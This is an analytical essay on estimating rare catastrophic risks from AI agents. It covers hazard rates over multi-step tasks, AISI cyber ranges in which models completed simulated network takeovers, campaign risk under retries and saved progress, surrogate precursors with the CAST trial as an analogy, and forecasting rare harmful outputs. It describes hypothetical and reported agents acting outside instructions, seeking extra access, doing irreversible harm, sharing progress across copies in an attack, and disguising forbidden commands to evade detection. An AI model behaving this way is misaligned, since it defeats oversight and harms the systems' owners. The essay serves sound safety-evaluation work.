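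That consistency is also a reason to doubt that the hazard rate rises. If a task requires a single skill, agents will succeed or fail every time depending on whether they have it. The matching length is then close to the original length, even though the hazard rate doesn't rise during the task. Zhao accepts that METR's data can't distinguish a rising hazard rate from tasks whose difficulty grows faster than the time people need. The test also assumes that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks, and that a long task begins like a short one. METR never tested the same task at several lengths, so its data can't be used to check the second assumption.

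The ratio of nearly 11 for Claude Opus 4.5 deserves less weight than it seems to, because Zhao's fits imply lower ratios for the same model. The fit to the original tasks, which used somewhat different rules for including and weighting runs, implies a ratio of 4.0, and the fit to the later set implies 5.6.

### An experiment that varied the length

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) varied the number of steps within the same kind of task. Mittal tested nine models on four types of artificial task, such as keeping track of account balances, and used a program to check each answer exactly. The average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and Mittal concludes from this that the hazard rate rises during a run.

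That comparison doesn't measure the hazard rate, because it includes steps taken after the first error. If an agent has a 5% chance of going wrong at each of 30 steps and never recovers, its accuracy averages 76% over the first ten steps and 27% over the last ten, even though its hazard rate is constant. Mittal reports that agents rarely recovered, so accuracy would have fallen whether or not the hazard rate rose. If they had never recovered, the drop from 58% to 44% would mean that most failures came early and the hazard rate for the group as a whole fell, probably because the weaker models failed first.

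The study's tool-use task is better evidence that the hazard rate rises. The agent had to follow a hidden chain of links, using a tool to reveal each one. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in every run with two or four links, in 87% of runs with eight, and in 13% with sixteen. With a constant hazard rate, 87% at eight links would imply about 76% at sixteen. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 67% to zero between eight and sixteen links, where a constant rate would give 45% at sixteen. The percentages look like fractions of only 15 runs, but chance is very unlikely to explain drops this large.

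The experiment tested older models on a puzzle, and not every model followed the pattern. Qwen2.5-7B succeeded more often with sixteen links than with four. A similar experiment could settle the question for current agents if it used realistic tasks, tested each task length many times and recorded the first error in every run.

Mittal's forecasts also show how easily differences between tasks can distort a product. The study gives an average reliability of 0.61 per step and projects 42% success on eight-step tasks, but 0.61⁸ is about 2%. The 42% may be an average of separate projections for each model and task, which the most reliable combinations would dominate. If one agent passes every step and another passes 22% of steps, their average reliability is also 0.61, but their average success rate on eight-step tasks is about 50%.

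### A network attack in 32 steps

AISI's cyber ranges are closer to the chains that worry evaluators of catastrophic risk. They are simulated computer networks whose weaknesses form a sequence of attack steps. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over completely, and would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 runs.

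If each step had the same pass rate p and the steps were independent, then p³² = 0.3 and p is about 96.3%. A run gets credit for step j only if it has passed the first j steps, which has probability pʲ. The average number of steps before the first failure, counting a finished run as 32, is therefore

p + p² + … + p³² = p(1 − p³²)/(1 − p) ≈ 18.

AISI reports an average of 22 steps per run. The three finished runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18 each, while a constant hazard rate predicts about 12. A falling hazard rate would have made the unsuccessful runs stop earlier than the constant rate predicts.

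Ten runs are too few to put much weight on this difference. If p were 96.3%, the average number of steps would typically vary by nearly four between sets of ten runs. Or p could be 97.6%, which would give an average of 22 steps and a completion rate of 46%. An agent with that completion rate would finish three or fewer runs out of ten about a quarter of the time.

Other models' results give some support to the same conclusion. GPT-5.5 also finished 3 of 10 runs, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), and a chart in The Decoder shows it averaging around 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished, whereas a model with that average and a constant pass rate at each step would finish about 22% of runs. But all three models attempted the same 32 steps, so one hard step late in the sequence could explain all three results.

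A late obstacle of that kind would mean that the pass rate isn't constant, but the steps could still be independent, since independent steps can have different pass rates. Runs that start at the beginning can't test independence, because nobody sees how the runs that failed at step 10 would have done at step 20. An evaluator could test it by starting agents at step 20 from a prepared state, as in the milestone method, and comparing their pass rate at that step with that of agents that got there by themselves.

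The point where a run stopped may not mark a failure, because AISI limited each run to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and the agents were still making progress at that limit. The runs also had no defenders and no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms, so the hazard rate at every step could be much higher against a defended network.

Over 32 steps, a small change in the pass rate per step greatly changes the completion rate. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs, which corresponds to a pass rate of 98.4% per step. An increase of two percentage points in that rate had doubled the completion rate. An evaluator who measured each step's pass rate to within two points would therefore have a poor estimate for the whole chain.

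AISI's next range, Zero Energy, is a better protected network in which AISI planted no route for the attacker. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. These all-or-nothing results fit the pattern in METR's repeated runs, where success depends largely on whether the model has the abilities a particular task requires. An average pass rate across several networks would be a poor predictor of the pass rate on any one of them.

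### Ability and willingness

In all of these tests, someone had asked the agent to do the task. AISI explicitly directed Mythos Preview to attack its network. The results are therefore mainly about dependence that comes from ability. For that part of a harmful chain, they support measuring the steps against one particular target and multiplying the conditional pass rates, but not multiplying average pass rates across many targets. They also give no strong reason to expect the later steps to become easier.

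Willingness can vary differently, because an agent may decide only once per run whether to attack. Suppose an agent decides to attack a network in one run out of 1,000, and then passes each of 32 steps 96.3% of the time. The full attack happens in 3 of every 10,000 runs. Over all runs, the hazard rate is 99.9% at the first step and 3.7% at each later one. An analyst who saw only the first step and assumed a constant hazard rate would estimate the probability of the full attack at about 1 in 10⁹⁶.

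Zhao's method could lead to the wrong conclusion in such a case, because it separates out differences between tasks but not differences between runs of the same task. Differences between runs would look like a hazard rate that falls within the task. Zhao found no clear sign of a falling hazard rate in METR's data, which suggests that runs of the same ordinary task don't differ very much. This is weak evidence about harmful chains, because an agent is willing to do ordinary work in nearly every run.

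Kwa and colleagues examined 32 failed runs by OpenAI's o1 and attributed 16 of them to the model abandoning the task too early. An agent might likewise abandon an attack partway through. If it had an extra 2% chance of stopping at each of the 32 steps for reasons unrelated to difficulty, its chance of completing an attack it had decided on would fall from 30% to 16%.

A directed test, such as AISI's, can't measure how often an agent would start the chain without being told to, or how often it would carry on. Those rates have to come from undirected runs that the evaluator lets continue well past the first harmful step.

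## From one attempt to many: retries and saved progress

With those rates, the chain rule gives the probability that a single run completes the chain. But a developer who releases an agent needs to know the probability that at least one of many uses produces the harmful behaviour, which *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* calls the aggregate risk.

The formula 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ gives this risk if the attempts are independent and each starts from scratch. It doesn't work when an attempt can start where the last one stopped. For example, an agent that obtained a password yesterday but failed to use it doesn't have to obtain it again today.

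### What a failure erases

In a 2026 preprint, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues model an agent's campaign as B attempts on a chain of k milestones, with each attempt aimed at one milestone. If the agent succeeds, it moves on to the next milestone. If it fails, a rule determines how much progress it loses. Under full reset, every failure sends the agent back to the start. Under full retention, the agent tries the same milestone again.

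Suppose every milestone has the same small pass rate p and the attempts are independent. Under full reset, the agent has to pass all k milestones in an unbroken row. Such a row could start at B − k + 1 points in the campaign, and each time it has probability pᵏ, so the risk is at most

(B − k + 1) × pᵏ ≈ B × pᵏ.

Under full retention, the k successes can come at any time, with any number of failures between them. There are about Bᵏ/k! ways to choose k attempts out of B, so the risk is about

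(Bp)ᵏ/k!,

as long as Bp is small.

Suppose a catastrophe requires passing four milestones in order, with 100 attempts in total and a 1 in 1,000 chance of success on each. Any given set of four attempts has a one in a trillion chance of all succeeding. If a failure erases all progress, the four successes must be consecutive. Such a run can start at 97 points, so the risk is about 1 in ten billion. If failures erase no progress, the successes can fall on any four of the 100 attempts. There are 3.9 million such combinations, so the risk is about 4 in a million.

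Many real tasks lie between these extremes because the agent can save its progress at some milestones but not at others. These checkpoints divide the chain into segments, and a failure erases only the progress within the current segment. If there are *a* segments, the agent needs one unbroken run of successes in each, and the risk is about Bᵃpᵏ/a! as long as every segment is still hard to complete. Setting *a* to 1 or *k* gives the two formulas above.

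| Attempts | Failures erase all progress | One checkpoint, after milestone 2 | Failures erase nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 200 million | 4 in a million |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 2 million | 1.9% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 20,000 | 99% |

All three columns use the same four pass rates, so an evaluator could know those rates exactly and still not know whether 10,000 attempts were safe.

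The server-maintenance agent is another example of this. Its four steps had probabilities of 1/100, 1/20, 1/10 and 1/5. If every failure sends it back to the start, it needs about 101,000 step attempts on average to cause a catastrophe. If it can save its progress after each step, it needs an average of 100 + 20 + 10 + 5 = 135.

### Which milestones need testing

Before release, the evaluator has only test results, and for a dangerous task these may all be failures. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues ask how many failed tests are enough to show that the risk of a whole campaign is below a chosen limit.

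The evaluator works out the pass rate p at which the risk would just reach the limit. If every milestone had that rate, N tests spread over the milestones would all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 2.5% gives N ≈ 3.7/p, which is the rule of three at a stricter confidence level.

For a chain of four milestones, a million attempts and a limit of 1 in 10,000, the critical pass rate is about 0.3% under full reset, and the evaluator needs about 1,200 failed tests in total. Under full retention, the critical rate is about 1 in 4 million, and the evaluator needs about 16 million failed tests, or sixteen for every attempt the agent will make. If the campaign were 10,000 times longer, the evaluator would need about ten times as many tests under full reset and about 10,000 times as many under full retention. So when the agent keeps its progress, the evaluator has to test on the scale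 of the deployment even if the task is divided into milestones.

Checkpoints also affect which milestones an evaluator should test. If the agent passes each milestone with probability p, completing a segment of ℓ milestones takes about 1/p^ℓ attempts. Suppose the critical pass rate is 1 in 1,000 per milestone, the agent gets a million attempts, and the only checkpoint comes after the third of four milestones. The first three milestones together take about a billion attempts, so the agent will rarely complete them. The fourth takes about a thousand, so an agent that reaches it will almost certainly pass. The campaign's risk is about 0.1%, and it depends almost entirely on the first three milestones. An evaluator learns very little from testing the fourth, because the agent could fail it 999 times out of 1,000 and still get through.

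Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that for rare risks and long campaigns, the most efficient plan divides the tests equally among the milestones in segments that the agent would rarely complete, and gives almost none to the other milestones. If a short segment takes about as many attempts as the campaign allows, its milestones get an intermediate share. For example, if the agent would complete the one-milestone segment about twice per campaign on average, that milestone gets roughly half as many tests as each of the other three.

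Steps that always succeed matter too, because they use up attempts. If the agent has to log in again after every failure, each new try at the hard step takes two attempts, so a campaign of a given length contains half as many tries. In a six-step example with three steps that always succeed, 100 attempts and a limit of 1%, counting the attempts those three steps use reduces the number of failed tests needed from 78 to 63.

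The equal split often requires tests of milestones that the agent has never reached by itself, and whole runs can't provide those tests. Claude Mythos Preview failed to finish Cooling Tower, a simulated network that AISI built to test attacks on industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing sections. Its failure is therefore weak evidence of how well it would have done against the industrial equipment. An evaluator who needed a pass rate for those later steps would have to start the agent there.

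### The conditions behind the formulas

The formulas look as if they apply only to an agent that makes the same blind attempt again and again. In fact, the upper limits also hold for an agent that changes its approach, remembers earlier attempts or takes advice from a user, provided it meets three conditions:

1. The agent moves only along the chain. It can't skip a milestone or reach the goal by another route, and each failure erases as much progress as the rule requires.
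2. Every attempt counts towards the total B, though the agent may stop early.
3. After every possible history, including everything the agent remembers, its chance of passing the next milestone is no higher than the rate in the evaluator's tests.

The proof works backwards from the end of the campaign. With one attempt left, the agent's chance of success is at most the tested rate. With two left, it can gain only by reaching a better position for the last attempt, and the tested rate also limits its chance of doing that. The same argument applies to each earlier attempt, so no strategy beats simple repetition at the tested rates.

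The condition that an agent can take no other route is a strong one. Højmark and colleagues saw agents find other routes even on highly sequential tasks. The condition is probably even less likely to hold in a campaign, because an agent that has failed at the same step fifty times has good reason to look for a way around it.

The third condition is the strictest form of the transport assumption, and an average pass rate is not enough to satisfy it. Suppose an agent attacks one company per campaign, and its pass rate at each of the four milestones is zero at 99 out of 100 companies and 10% at the other. The average pass rate at every milestone is then 1 in 1,000, as in the table above. But at the weak company, an agent that keeps its progress will complete the chain within 100 attempts about 99% of the time. Averaged across campaigns, the risk is therefore about 1%, whereas the formula gives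 4 in a million. If failures erase all progress, the risk is about 9 in 100,000, whereas the formula gives 1 in ten billion.

Success at one milestone reveals that the company is weak, just as it reveals the state of the hidden on-off variable in the preprint's own example. To meet the condition in the example, the evaluator would have to use the weak company's 10% rate as the cap. Averaging whole-chain probabilities doesn't cause this problem if every attempt is a complete run against a freshly chosen company, because the expected number of catastrophes is then the average probability times the number of runs.

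### Forty failures from 2024

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply their method to a set of runs that all failed, taken from the original 2024 milestone study. In that study, Phuong and colleagues gave two Google models, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a task called "Implement paper". Each model had ten runs at each of four milestones and failed all forty.

At 97.5% confidence, forty failures are consistent with a pass rate of up to about 8.8% at every milestone, since (1 − 0.088)⁴⁰ is about 0.025. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues then look for the longest campaign with a completion risk of at most 1%. Under full reset, the simple formula requires

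(B − 3) × 0.088⁴ ≤ 0.01,

which allows up to 169 attempts. The formula slightly overstates the risk, because a new row can start only after the previous one has failed. A computer search over all the pass rates consistent with the record raises the number to 185. Under full retention, the same record covers only 10 attempts.

Ten attempts is very few. The evaluators made forty, and if an agent that keeps its progress also made forty, the record would be consistent with a completion risk of up to about 47%.

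Extra testing helps far more under one rule than the other. The table uses the same 1% limit and 97.5% confidence level, and the simple formula for full reset.

| Milestones | Failed tests at each | Attempts covered if failures erase all progress | Attempts covered if failures erase nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 4 | 40 | 37,061 | 37 |
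| 3 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 10 | 222,455 | 31 |

The last row is a reason for caution about the full-reset column. Going from four milestones to six, with ten failures at each, raises the number of attempts covered from 169 to more than 222,000, so an evaluator could seemingly get a much better result just by cutting the same task into smaller pieces. The better result would be justified only if each new piece were a separate obstacle, with a pass rate that stayed low even after the agent had passed all the others. If one missing skill caused the failures at all six milestones, an agent that learned it might pass them all.

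The campaign figures are valid only if the three conditions hold. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply their method to an existing record and do not test it on real campaigns. The two Gemini models are long out of date, so the example is useful for its method but not as evidence about current agents.

### Why the original limit was 1 in 2,700

Phuong and colleagues had reported a different figure for the same forty failures, an upper limit of less than 1 in 2,700. That limit applies to one complete trial, in which the agent starts at the first milestone and continues until it fails or finishes. They made no claim about repeated trials.

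The two figures also involve different kinds of probability. The original limit is a Bayesian credible bound. Someone who starts out believing that every pass rate is equally likely should be 97.5% sure, after the forty failures, that the true pass rate is below the limit. Starting from a different belief would change the limit.

The campaign figures are confidence statements, which describe how often a procedure goes wrong. If the three conditions hold, an evaluator who follows the procedure will wrongly approve a campaign that exceeds the 1% limit at most 2.5% of the time, whatever the true pass rates are. This doesn't mean there is a 97.5% chance that a particular agent is safe, because calculating that chance would also require a starting belief about the agent.

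If the milestones are independent, the confidence limit for a single trial is about 1 in 17,000, roughly a sixth of the credible bound of 1 in 2,700. The credible bound is higher because it starts from the assumption that a pass rate above 50% is at least as likely as one below it, and ten failures per milestone still leave some probability on fairly high rates. If repeated trials each start from scratch, the credible bound keeps the total risk below 1% for 27 trials, and the confidence limit does so for 166.

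If the agent keeps its progress, a limit on the single-trial success rate still gives a limit on the campaign's risk, but it is useful only for short campaigns. The campaign's risk is at most the single-trial success rate multiplied by the number of ways to choose k attempts out of B. For the forty failures, the limit of 1 in 17,000 covers 9 attempts by this method, close to the exact figure of 10. But with four milestones and 100 attempts, the multiplier is 3.9 million, so even a single-trial rate of 1 in 10,000 gives no useful limit. That rate could come from four milestones with pass rates of 10% each, or from three certain milestones and one with a pass rate of 1 in 10,000. With full retention and 100 attempts, the completion risk is about 99% in the first case and 1% in the second. The evaluator needs the separate pass rates to tell these cases apart, because their product is the same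 in both.

### Memory, shared files and parallel copies

Full reset reasonably describes an agent that starts each run on a clean machine, with no memory of earlier runs and no access to anything they left behind. Even then, it applies only between runs, because within a run the agent can usually repeat a failed command without losing its earlier work. One long run is therefore already a campaign with saved progress.

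Results from ordinary cyber tests show how much these retries can matter. AISI found that success rates rose steadily with the amount of text a model was allowed to process on each task. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the limit was at least 10 million tokens, and some took up to 50 million, so the same models would have failed those tasks in shorter tests. It also found that newer models gained more from larger limits than older ones did. A failed test is therefore evidence about a deployed attempt only if the deployed agent gets no more time than the tested one, and this condition matters more with each generation of models.

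An agent with lasting memory is closer to full retention. If it writes down a password, installs a program or records which computers it has already searched, the next run can build on that work. It may also learn from its failures, which breaks the third condition. Suppose the agent's first attempt at each of four milestones succeeds 1 time in 1,000, but the error message from that attempt raises its chance to 1 in 10 from then on. Tests that reset the agent each time would show a pass rate of 1 in 1,000 per milestone, however often the evaluator repeated them. With that rate, the full-retention formula gives a 4 in a million chance of completing the chain within 100 attempts, which is far too low, because an agent that kept both its progress and what it learned would complete it about 99% of the time.

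Parallel copies of an agent can be much more likely to complete the chain if they share their progress. Suppose 100 copies each make 100 attempts, with the usual four milestones and a pass rate of 1 in 1,000 for each milestone, and each copy keeps its own progress between attempts. If the copies are isolated, the chance that at least one completes the chain is about 0.04%. If any copy can continue from the furthest point another has reached, they act like one agent with 10,000 attempts, and the chance is about 99%. Copies meant to be isolated may find a way to share, as in the July attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that agents in that attack passed some milestones they could not have reached alone, often because others risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

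If agents have memory, shared storage or any possible channel between copies, an evaluator should assume that they keep all their progress between attempts unless there is evidence against it. This is the most cautious rule, because an agent that sometimes loses progress can't do better than one that never does. It doesn't account for learning or alternative routes, and under it a clean record is much weaker evidence of safety.

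Developers have some control over which rule applies. They can restore machines to a clean state after each run, cancel any passwords the agent has used, delete its notes and block contact between copies. In the first table, at 10,000 attempts, the risk is 1 in 20,000 if the agent can save its progress only after the second milestone, and 99% if it can save after every milestone. A developer who tried to get the same reduction by making the agent less capable or less willing would have to cut its pass rate at every milestone about fiftyfold.

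An evaluator can check whether such measures work by running the same agent repeatedly with and without them. If the tenth attempt does no better than the first and starts no further along the chain, the agent is plausibly being fully reset between attempts. If later attempts start further along or succeed more often, the evaluator should measure their pass rates as well as those of fresh attempts.

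## Frequent early steps or informative late steps

An evaluator who can't build prepared states for the later steps of a chain, or doesn't trust them, can instead count a precursor, which is an observable event earlier in the chain than the catastrophe, and then judge how often it would lead to the catastrophe:

risk = rate of the precursor × probability of catastrophe given the precursor.

Any step can serve as the precursor. An early step happens often enough for testers to count, but they must then estimate the probabilities of most of the chain by judgement. Choosing a late step leaves little to judgement, though that step may never happen in the tests.

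### What a thousand whole runs can measure

The server-maintenance agent causes a catastrophe in 1 of every 100,000 runs. In 1,000 runs started from the beginning, an average of 10 reach step 1 (acting outside instructions). The averages for the later steps are 0.5 for looking for extra access, 0.05 for obtaining it and 0.01 for irreversible harm.

Ten cases give the rate of step 1 to within about 30%, which is tolerable, but only 1 in 1,000 of those cases would end in catastrophe, and the runs provide almost no information about that fraction. Counting step 3 instead leaves only the final factor of 1/5 to judgement, but there is a 95% chance that no run reaches step 3. If none does, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/1,000 for the rate of step 3. Multiplying by 1/5 gives an upper limit on the risk of 60 in 100,000, which is sixty times the true value.

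These figures are for an evaluator who knows the later factors exactly. The table also gives the limits for an evaluator who thinks each later factor could be three or ten times higher (but never above 100%). In the table, the evaluator has counted ten cases of step 1 and none of the later steps. The limits are in catastrophes per 100,000 runs, with 95% confidence in the counted rate, and the true figure is 1.

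| Step counted | Later factors known exactly | Each could be 3 times higher | Each could be 10 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Acts outside its instructions | 1.7 | 46 | 850 |
| 2. Looks for extra access | 6 | 54 | 300 |
| 3. Obtains that access | 60 | 180 | 300 |
| 4. Does irreversible harm | 300 | 300 | 300 |

If the evaluator knows the later factors well, step 1 is by far the best step to count. With threefold uncertainty about each factor, counting step 1 is barely better than counting step 2. With tenfold uncertainty, it gives a worse limit than noting only that no catastrophe happened.

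The best step to count also depends on the number of runs. After 100,000 runs with the expected number of cases at each step, the limits in the threefold column would be about 28, 11, 6 and 5. A developer with a large testing budget should therefore count later steps than a developer with a small one.

Evaluators often compare two versions of a model, for example before and after safety training. The chance that a test detects a real difference is called its power, and it depends heavily on how common the counted event is. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the event's rate has halved, at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about 4,700 runs of each version when counting step 1, but about 940,000 when counting step 3. Counting the early step gives far more power for the same number of runs, but a fall in its rate is useful only if the risk of catastrophe falls too.

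### Surrogate endpoints and the CAST trial

Medical researchers make the same trade-off when they test a drug. Counting deaths may take thousands of patients and many years, so they often measure a surrogate endpoint that they can observe sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict criterion for when this is legitimate. A test of whether the treatment has no effect on the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it has no effect on the true endpoint.

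According to *Informed decision‐making*, the key condition is that the surrogate captures all of the treatment's influence on the true endpoint, so predicting that endpoint isn't enough. Patients with the same surrogate readings must have the same risk whether or not they received the treatment. Any effect on the surrogate must also change the average risk of the true endpoint.

Few surrogates can meet this standard. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it very high and probably unrealistic, and *Survival and Surrogate Biomarkers in Interventional Oncology Trials* describes the definition as sound but impractical for most trials. Molenberghs (2002) says that Prentice's working conditions are equivalent to his definition only when the endpoints are yes-or-no events. That restriction doesn't matter here, since a run either takes a step or doesn't.

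The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) became the standard warning about surrogates. A heart attack can leave the heart prone to extra beats. According to the usual account, quoted in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, doctors wanted to suppress these beats because they make the heart pump less well and can turn into a fatal loss of rhythm. The extra beats were thus an early step on a known route to death, and some drugs reliably suppressed them.

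The trial enrolled heart attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour, according to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*. The researchers randomly assigned each patient to a drug or a placebo only after checking that a drug suppressed the patient's extra beats. The drugs were a success by this surrogate measure, but after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on two of the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), Journal Watch (1991) reports.

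Disturbed heart rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Fainting, non-fatal episodes of dangerously fast rhythm and worsening heart failure were about equally common in both groups, so a researcher who had tracked these possible warning signs as well as the extra beats would still have missed the harm. The final report on the two drugs could not explain how they killed people.

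*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later applied the result to patients with quite different heart conditions, without direct evidence. A surrogate can fail for one treatment in one group of patients and work for another treatment or group. Likewise, a precursor that tracked the risk under one method of safety training may not track it under the next.

### When training removes only the visible step

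For an AI system, the treatment is a change such as new safety training, the surrogate is the rate of an early step, such as step 1, and the true endpoint is the catastrophe. Prentice's key condition then requires that training not change the probability of catastrophe after step 1, or the probability of catastrophe in runs where the evaluator records no step 1. If this condition holds and the second probability is zero, halving the rate of step 1 halves the total risk.

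Training can easily break the first part. In 100,000 runs, the server-maintenance agent acts outside its instructions 1,000 times. Suppose 900 of these are careless slips that never lead to a later step, and the other 100 are deliberate. In half of the deliberate cases, the agent goes on to look for extra access, and these 50 cases lead to one catastrophe on average. Training that removes only the slips has the following effect.

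| In 100,000 runs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Acts outside its instructions | 1,000 | 100 |
| Looks for extra access | 50 | 50 |
| Obtains that access | 5 | 5 |
| Does irreversible harm | 1 | 1 |

The precursor's rate has fallen tenfold, but the risk hasn't changed. An evaluator who keeps the old factor of 1 in 1,000 for the rest of the chain would now put the risk at 1 in a million, which is ten times too low. This is quite plausible, because slips are common enough to give a training process plenty of examples to correct, while the deliberate cases are rare.

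The second part fails if the model learns to take step 1 in a form that the test doesn't recognise. For example, it might stop running forbidden commands directly and put them in a script that runs later. The recorded rate of step 1 would fall, but the catastrophes would continue in runs where the test detected nothing.

An evaluator who counts only precursors can also miss real improvements. If the company tightens its access controls so that step 3 succeeds one time in 1,000 instead of one in ten, the risk falls a hundredfold, but the rate of step 1 stays the same.

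CAST's researchers discovered the problem because they could count 89 deaths. An AI evaluator has no catastrophes to count, but can test Prentice's condition with step 2 in place of the catastrophe. In the example, the share of step 1 cases that lead to step 2 rises from 1 in 20 to 1 in 2 after training. Ten thousand runs of the trained model should produce about ten cases of step 1, and about five of them would go on to step 2. If training had reduced slips and deliberate cases equally, an average of only half a case would do so. This check takes far less testing than measuring the catastrophe rate, though it can't detect a change in what happens after step 2.

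### Replacing a count with a score

A count of harmful replies doesn't include the times a model nearly misbehaved. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues instead estimate a continuous score for each query (a message sent to the model). This score, the elicitation probability, is the probability that a reply to the query shows the harmful behaviour. A query that the model refuses nearly every time may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million, which is informative even if no test produces a harmful reply.

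The highest of these probabilities account for much of the risk, so the researchers forecast how high they will get as the number of queries grows. They convert each probability p into a score,

s = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, implies that for many distributions the upper tail follows

ln(fraction of queries scoring above s) ≈ as + b,

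where a is negative. Jones and colleagues fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to the rarer queries expected after release.

On this line, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved from −8 to −4. If it keeps halving, one query in 10,000 will exceed 1 in 100, one in 100,000 will exceed 1 in 10, and one in a million will exceed 32%. Testers can thus use a thousand queries that probably produced no harmful reply to forecast a query that would produce one about a third of the time.

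This increases statistical power without moving to an earlier step, if the score is the probability of the harm. Measuring that probability directly takes a lot of computation, so the researchers tried three proxies in their tests of whether models would give instructions for making dangerous substances.

| Proxy | Cost for each query | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of one particular harmful answer, word for word | One calculation | Misses every other way of giving the same information |
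| Probability of a key word, given the query and the start of that answer | One calculation | Assumes that the user can write the start of the model's reply |
| Fraction of sampled replies that contain the key word | 100 to 500 replies | Can't measure very small probabilities, and the key word may appear in a useless answer |

Choosing a score therefore involves the same trade-off between power and validity. The proxies that take the least computation can measure tiny probabilities but are less directly related to the harm. Jones and colleagues used them for most of their experiments because they needed tens of thousands of scored queries to check the forecasts.

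### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 substances and divided them into small test sets and large simulated deployments. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability in deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. This difference is important because an underestimate gives false reassurance.

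According to Jones and colleagues, 72% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the true value, or 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. If the 72% figure and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

With sampled replies, the proxy closest to the harm, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. But sampling 100 replies can't measure probabilities much below 1 in 100, which left less room for large errors. The researchers also used multiple-choice questions to test whether models would choose to seek power, avoid being switched off or copy themselves elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. When no test query had pushed that probability above one half, which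 is when a developer most needs a forecast, the errors were 0.14 for their forecasts and 0.18 for the simpler method.

All of this assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and that adversaries don't adapt their queries to the model's answers. The simulated deployments were constructed in a way that satisfied both assumptions, and they were at most a thousand times larger than the test sets. The researchers acknowledge that real deployments may exceed that ratio and may involve new kinds of use and attackers who adapt.

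A person who tries many wordings of a question and builds on the most promising ones could end up sending queries that are much more likely to get a harmful answer than those the developer tested. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model reword harmful questions 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. Rewording alone often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one question to the model Llama-3.1-8B, the estimate rose from about 1 in 7 million to about 1 in 700.

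The forecast can fail even without an adversary. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied it to real user prompts marked as toxic, scoring each by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven models. Random error would usually make this forecast too high, so eleven underestimates suggest that the tail didn't continue along the fitted line.

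This can happen when a dangerous kind of query is too rare to appear in the test set but common enough to turn up after release. The scores of ordinary queries may not indicate that such queries exist, so a better curve can't solve this problem.

### Newer ways to measure the rare event itself

Several methods from 2026 are designed to avoid weak proxies by making the harmful behaviour itself easier to measure. Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more frequent, then correct for the change by importance sampling, as in Kahn and Mann's loaded-dice example. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies.

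The resulting estimates can replace the word-for-word proxy in a forecast. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their reworded questions to predict the worst case among the other 70%, with good results. But they split the questions at random, so different wordings of the same question could appear in both sets, making the test and deployment sets more alike than they would be in practice. The method also needs access to the model's internals and relies on an AI judge to recognise harmful answers.

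Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, reverse the changes that safety training made to the probability of each possible next token. They continue in the same direction, past the model as it was before that training, until the failure is common enough to count. They measure the failure rate there and how quickly it changes, then extrapolate back to the trained model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. About 1,000 checked replies were enough to estimate failure rates as low as 1 in 100,000, the catastrophe rate in the server example.

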